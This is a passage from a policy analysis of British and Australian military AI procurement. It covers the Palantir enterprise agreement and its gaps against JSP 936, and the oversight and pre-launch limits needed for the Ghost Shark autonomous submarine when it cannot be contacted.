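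On 17 December, the Ministry of Defence decided on a second enterprise agreement with Palantir. A standstill period of eight working days followed over Christmas, according to the ministry's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2025). The ministry signed on 30 December, the day the standstill ended. The agreement is worth £240.6 million over three years from April 2026, more than three times as much as the first.

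The Ministry of Defence again held no competition. Its *UK5* (2025), the notice it published before signing, argued that only Palantir could license and fully support the existing software. A new supplier would have to rebuild the underlying system, get it through security approval again and retrain staff, which would disrupt operations and planning. These problems are probably real, but they exist because the ministry built its systems on Palantir's software under an agreement that it hadn't advertised either.

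The Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), the notice of the signed contract, describes the software as supporting "live operational decision making", so JSP 936 should apply to any AI in it. The two notices contain very little of what JSP 936 requires.

| Demand in JSP 936 | What the two notices contain |
|---|---|
| An official who accepts the AI risk | A contact for the contract, but no owner of the risk |
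| Evidence of performance in stated conditions | A duty to meet "programme requirements", which the notices don't describe |
| A description of human involvement | Nothing on who checks or approves the software's output |
| Access to data, algorithms and models | Nothing |
| Monitoring in service | Reports every three months on availability and support, but none on accuracy |

The contract notice also lists eight social commitments, including jobs for young people and the health of Palantir's workforce. It lists no safety terms, but procurement notices are standard forms, so the contract itself may still contain some.

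By law, the ministry had to publish the contract within 90 days or state publicly why it was withholding it. Amin (2026) reported in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract*, on the news site Democracy for Sale, that it did neither. The notice offered a redacted copy on request, which the law doesn't provide for. An official later attributed the failure to an "admin error". On 12 November, more than six months after the deadline, the ministry had still not published the contract.

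The Ministry of Defence did publish a redacted version of the earlier contract, *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd / UK MoD Enterprise Agreement (EA) 2022-2025*. Palantir had to keep records connected with the contract for at least six years after it ended and show relevant ones to the National Audit Office, which audits the government's accounts. For large commercial contracts, America's GAO normally has access to records for three years after the final payment. The ministry's main conditions prevailed over Palantir's own terms of use if the two conflicted, which limited the company's power to restrict audits through its licence.

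That contract predates JSP 936, and the published copy gives only the titles of its schedules, including those on the acceptance procedure and the exit plan. The audit rights are mainly useful for checking money and performance, not for finding out whether the software logged which officer accepted a target.

A British-led fund ordered Altius drones from Anduril for Ukraine in March 2025. JSP 936 does not clearly cover this order. Its rules on foreign AI apply to systems that Britain will use, and its rules on sharing AI with partners apply to systems that Britain developed, but the Altius is an American drone for Ukrainian troops. Officials could still have asked Anduril for test results under jamming before ordering, since earlier Altius drones had performed poorly under jamming in Ukraine.

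### Parliament and the direct award

In the House of Commons on 10 February 2026, the opposition's defence spokesman, James Cartlidge, demanded an explanation for the lack of competition. He accepted that the ministry rightly awards many contracts to a single supplier. His main concern was Peter Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington, whose consultancy had worked for Palantir. The defence minister Luke Pollard replied that Mandelson had no influence and that the defence secretary had made the decision alone, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Ministry of Defence* (2026).

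The chair of the Defence Committee also asked why there had been no competition. Pollard cited the technical case for Palantir, and in a written answer in March he added the need to keep critical capabilities running (Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026)). His colleague Lord Coaker also cited the company's delivery record in the House of Lords (UK Defence Journal's *Baroness warns of unpleasant smell over Palantir contract*).

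Two MPs asked how the ministry would stop using Palantir's software. Pollard said he took dependence on a supplier seriously and kept all contracts under review, but he didn't describe an exit plan. The 2022 agreement had let the ministry withdraw with 20 working days' notice. That right is of limited use if replacing the software means rebuilding the system and retraining its users.

Pollard's most specific assurance was that British defence data stays in the United Kingdom and that Palantir can't make changes without the ministry's consent. This resembles the control over suppliers that President Trump ordered American agencies to seek four months later. But Pollard was speaking mainly about data and the systems that hold it, so it isn't clear whether Palantir also needs consent to install a new version of its software. If it does, the ministry could test each version before accepting it.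 He said only that safeguards for AI already existed, without naming JSP 936 or any test.

Criticism grew later in the year, when the Commons science and technology committee called Palantir's role across the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to UKPOL's *MPs Warn Palantir Role in Public Sector Is a Weak Point*. In October, Amin and Geoghegan (2026) reported in *Revealed* that Palantir had led a review of how the ministry buys software. The review began around the time of the partnership and continued while the ministry awarded the new contract. It recommended less paperwork, fewer points at which officials can block a purchase, and freedom to expand proven contracts without new competitions. The ministry rejected only one of the 35 recommendations outright.

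Faster buying can help the armed forces, and even Sue Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, who criticised the review, accepted that defence purchasing is too slow. But a supplier can see an assurance check under JSP 936 as paperwork or a veto point, so a company that sells the software shouldn't decide which checks are unnecessary.

### Ghost Shark

Ghost Shark began in 2022 as a joint project between Anduril, the Australian navy and the defence department's research agency, the Defence Science and Technology Group. Anduril based it on the Dive-XL, a large underwater vehicle.

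Sources disagree about who paid for the prototypes. Anduril (2025) described a three-year "co-development contract" worth A$140 million, and Janes describes it as co-funded and worth US$100 million, roughly the same sum at the time. But European Security & Defence (2025) reports that the government alone had invested about A$140 million, the full value of the contract. The split could matter for safety because a company that pays for a design has a stronger case for keeping its technical records to itself.

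Australia started preparing for production before it ordered the Ghost Shark fleet. Majumdar's *Australia expedites development of Ghost Shark XL-AUV* reports that an "early works contract" paid for a factory, with the aim of having the first production vessel ready by the end of 2025. The Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025) announced the main contract in September 2025. The contract is worth A$1.7 billion and covers delivery, maintenance and further development over five years. The number of vessels is undisclosed, so outsiders can't work out the price of each.

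Anduril opened the factory in Sydney on 31 October. It had begun low-rate production and planned to reach full-rate production in 2026 (Majumdar, *Anduril opens facility to produce Ghost Shark AUV*). David Goodrich, the head of Anduril's Australian business, expected the first vessels to enter service in January 2026, four months after the contract (Shephard, *Anduril Australia wins A$1.7 billion Ghost Shark XL-AUV contract*).

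At the opening, the defence industry minister Pat Conroy praised the move from concept to reality in under three years and said all three prototypes had arrived on budget (Conroy (2025), in *Anduril Sydney Production Facility Opening*). That record is better than that of many naval programmes and reflects good project management, but it isn't evidence of how the vessel behaves when its navigation fails.

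The research agency's role could help with assurance, because government scientists who worked on the vessel should know its weaknesses better than a buyer who sees only the finished product. But they would be judging a project they helped create, so a separate team should check their conclusions.

According to Rahmat's *Australia acquires Ghost Shark XL-AUVs for navy*, Ghost Shark's official roles are intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and strike. "Strike" could mean launching a torpedo, laying mines or firing a missile, and each needs different safeguards. A mine, for example, needs its own time limit because it may stay active for weeks after the vessel leaves, whereas a torpedo attack is over in minutes.

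### Override without communication

Seawater blocks most radio signals, so a submerged vessel can't use the satellite links that control many drones unless it comes close to the surface and raises an antenna, which an enemy may detect. Sound travels much further underwater than radio, but it is slow and carries little data. An acoustic message from a ship 30 kilometres away takes about 20 seconds to arrive, and an enemy may also hear it.

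If a Ghost Shark raised its antenna once every 24 hours, an order to call off an attack would wait 12 hours on average, and sometimes nearly a full day. At three knots, the vessel would travel about 67 kilometres in 12 hours. If two countries agreed a ceasefire just after the vessel's last contact, it could still sink a ship before its commanders could reach it.

A vessel in this position couldn't meet the American definition of an operator-supervised weapon, because nobody could step in before unacceptable damage occurred. It might still count as semi-autonomous if an officer selected a particular warship as the target before the vessel left. But that warship may have sailed by the time the vessel arrives, and a ferry may have taken its place.

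The navy therefore has to exercise most of its control before launch, by setting limits that the vessel can apply on its own:

- Area: a boundary outside which the weapon stays locked, with a margin for navigation error. Satellite navigation doesn't work underwater, and a vessel whose position estimate drifts by 1 per cent of the distance travelled would be two kilometres off after 200 kilometres.
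- Time: an hour at which permission to attack expires. An onboard clock can enforce this without any message from outside.
- Targets: what the vessel may attack, how certain it must be, and what it must never attack.
- Missed contact: whether it keeps watching, locks its weapon or goes home when an expected message doesn't arrive.
- Faults: whether it surfaces, settles on the seabed or tries to return. Surfacing helps with recovery but could put it in the path of a ship or in enemy hands.

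The strictest rule would keep the weapon locked until the vessel received a new order for each attack. That rule comes closest to ordinary human control, but the vessel would have to raise its antenna near its target, where detection is most dangerous. A permission that expires is a reasonable compromise for a short mission against warships in an area without civilian traffic. In a busy strait, where the ships nearby change every hour, requiring a new order for each attack would be much safer.

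These limits are easier to test than target recognition. Enforcing a time limit and a boundary takes only simple software, which engineers can keep separate from the program that plans the mission. Testers can feed the vessel a false position or withhold an expected message and see whether the weapon locks. They would have to repeat these tests after updates, since the contract pays for five years of further development.

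Australia is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires it to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The limits also matter to this review, because a torpedo that is lawful against warships in a closed military area could be unlawful in a vessel that can't distinguish warships from civilian ships. Reviewers need the target rules and test results as well as the torpedo's specification, and a change that widens the list of targets calls for another review. Article 36 doesn't require governments to publish their findings.

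An audit may also have to wait until the vessel returns, and if it sinks, its logs are lost. If the vessel sent a short record of its position, software version and weapon status at each contact, investigators would still have some evidence.

### Comparison with American practice

The Pentagon and the British Ministry of Defence both send greater risks to more senior people, but they rate risk differently. In the United States, the severity and probability of a hazard determine who can accept it, and three senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons. In Britain, approval depends on an ethical rating that applies to software as well as weapons. A British version of Maven would therefore need approval under JSP 936 even if no one classed it as a weapon, whereas in the United States it might never reach the senior reviewers. NATO's purchase of Maven falls under neither country's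 system. In Australia, Conroy and the defence minister, Richard Marles, announced the Ghost Shark purchase, but accepting the risk of a particular armed mission is a separate decision that needs an official who knows that mission's limits.

British law requires more openness about contracts than American law, because the ministry must publish them or explain why it hasn't. Outsiders have still learned more about some American programmes, because GAO and the Pentagon's test office have published criticism of them. GAO's report on the Army's command network, for example, disclosed that testers had postponed a review of its vulnerabilities. The British notices for Palantir contain nothing comparable. A redacted contract would show whether the ministry had asked for safety evidence, but judging the software itself would require test results.

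The American safety standard calls for a log of hazards and a signed acceptance of each risk, but not for a single connected argument like the British safety case. Under JSP 936, the supplier should provide evidence for the safety case and the ministry's risk owners should judge whether it is sufficient, but the policy doesn't specify who writes the case. Anduril or Palantir would have to write the technical parts, because only the company knows its software well enough. The armed forces should write the parts about use, such as how many targets an officer checks in an hour or how long a submarine goes without contact, because a supplier can only guess at those and has a reason to guess favourably.
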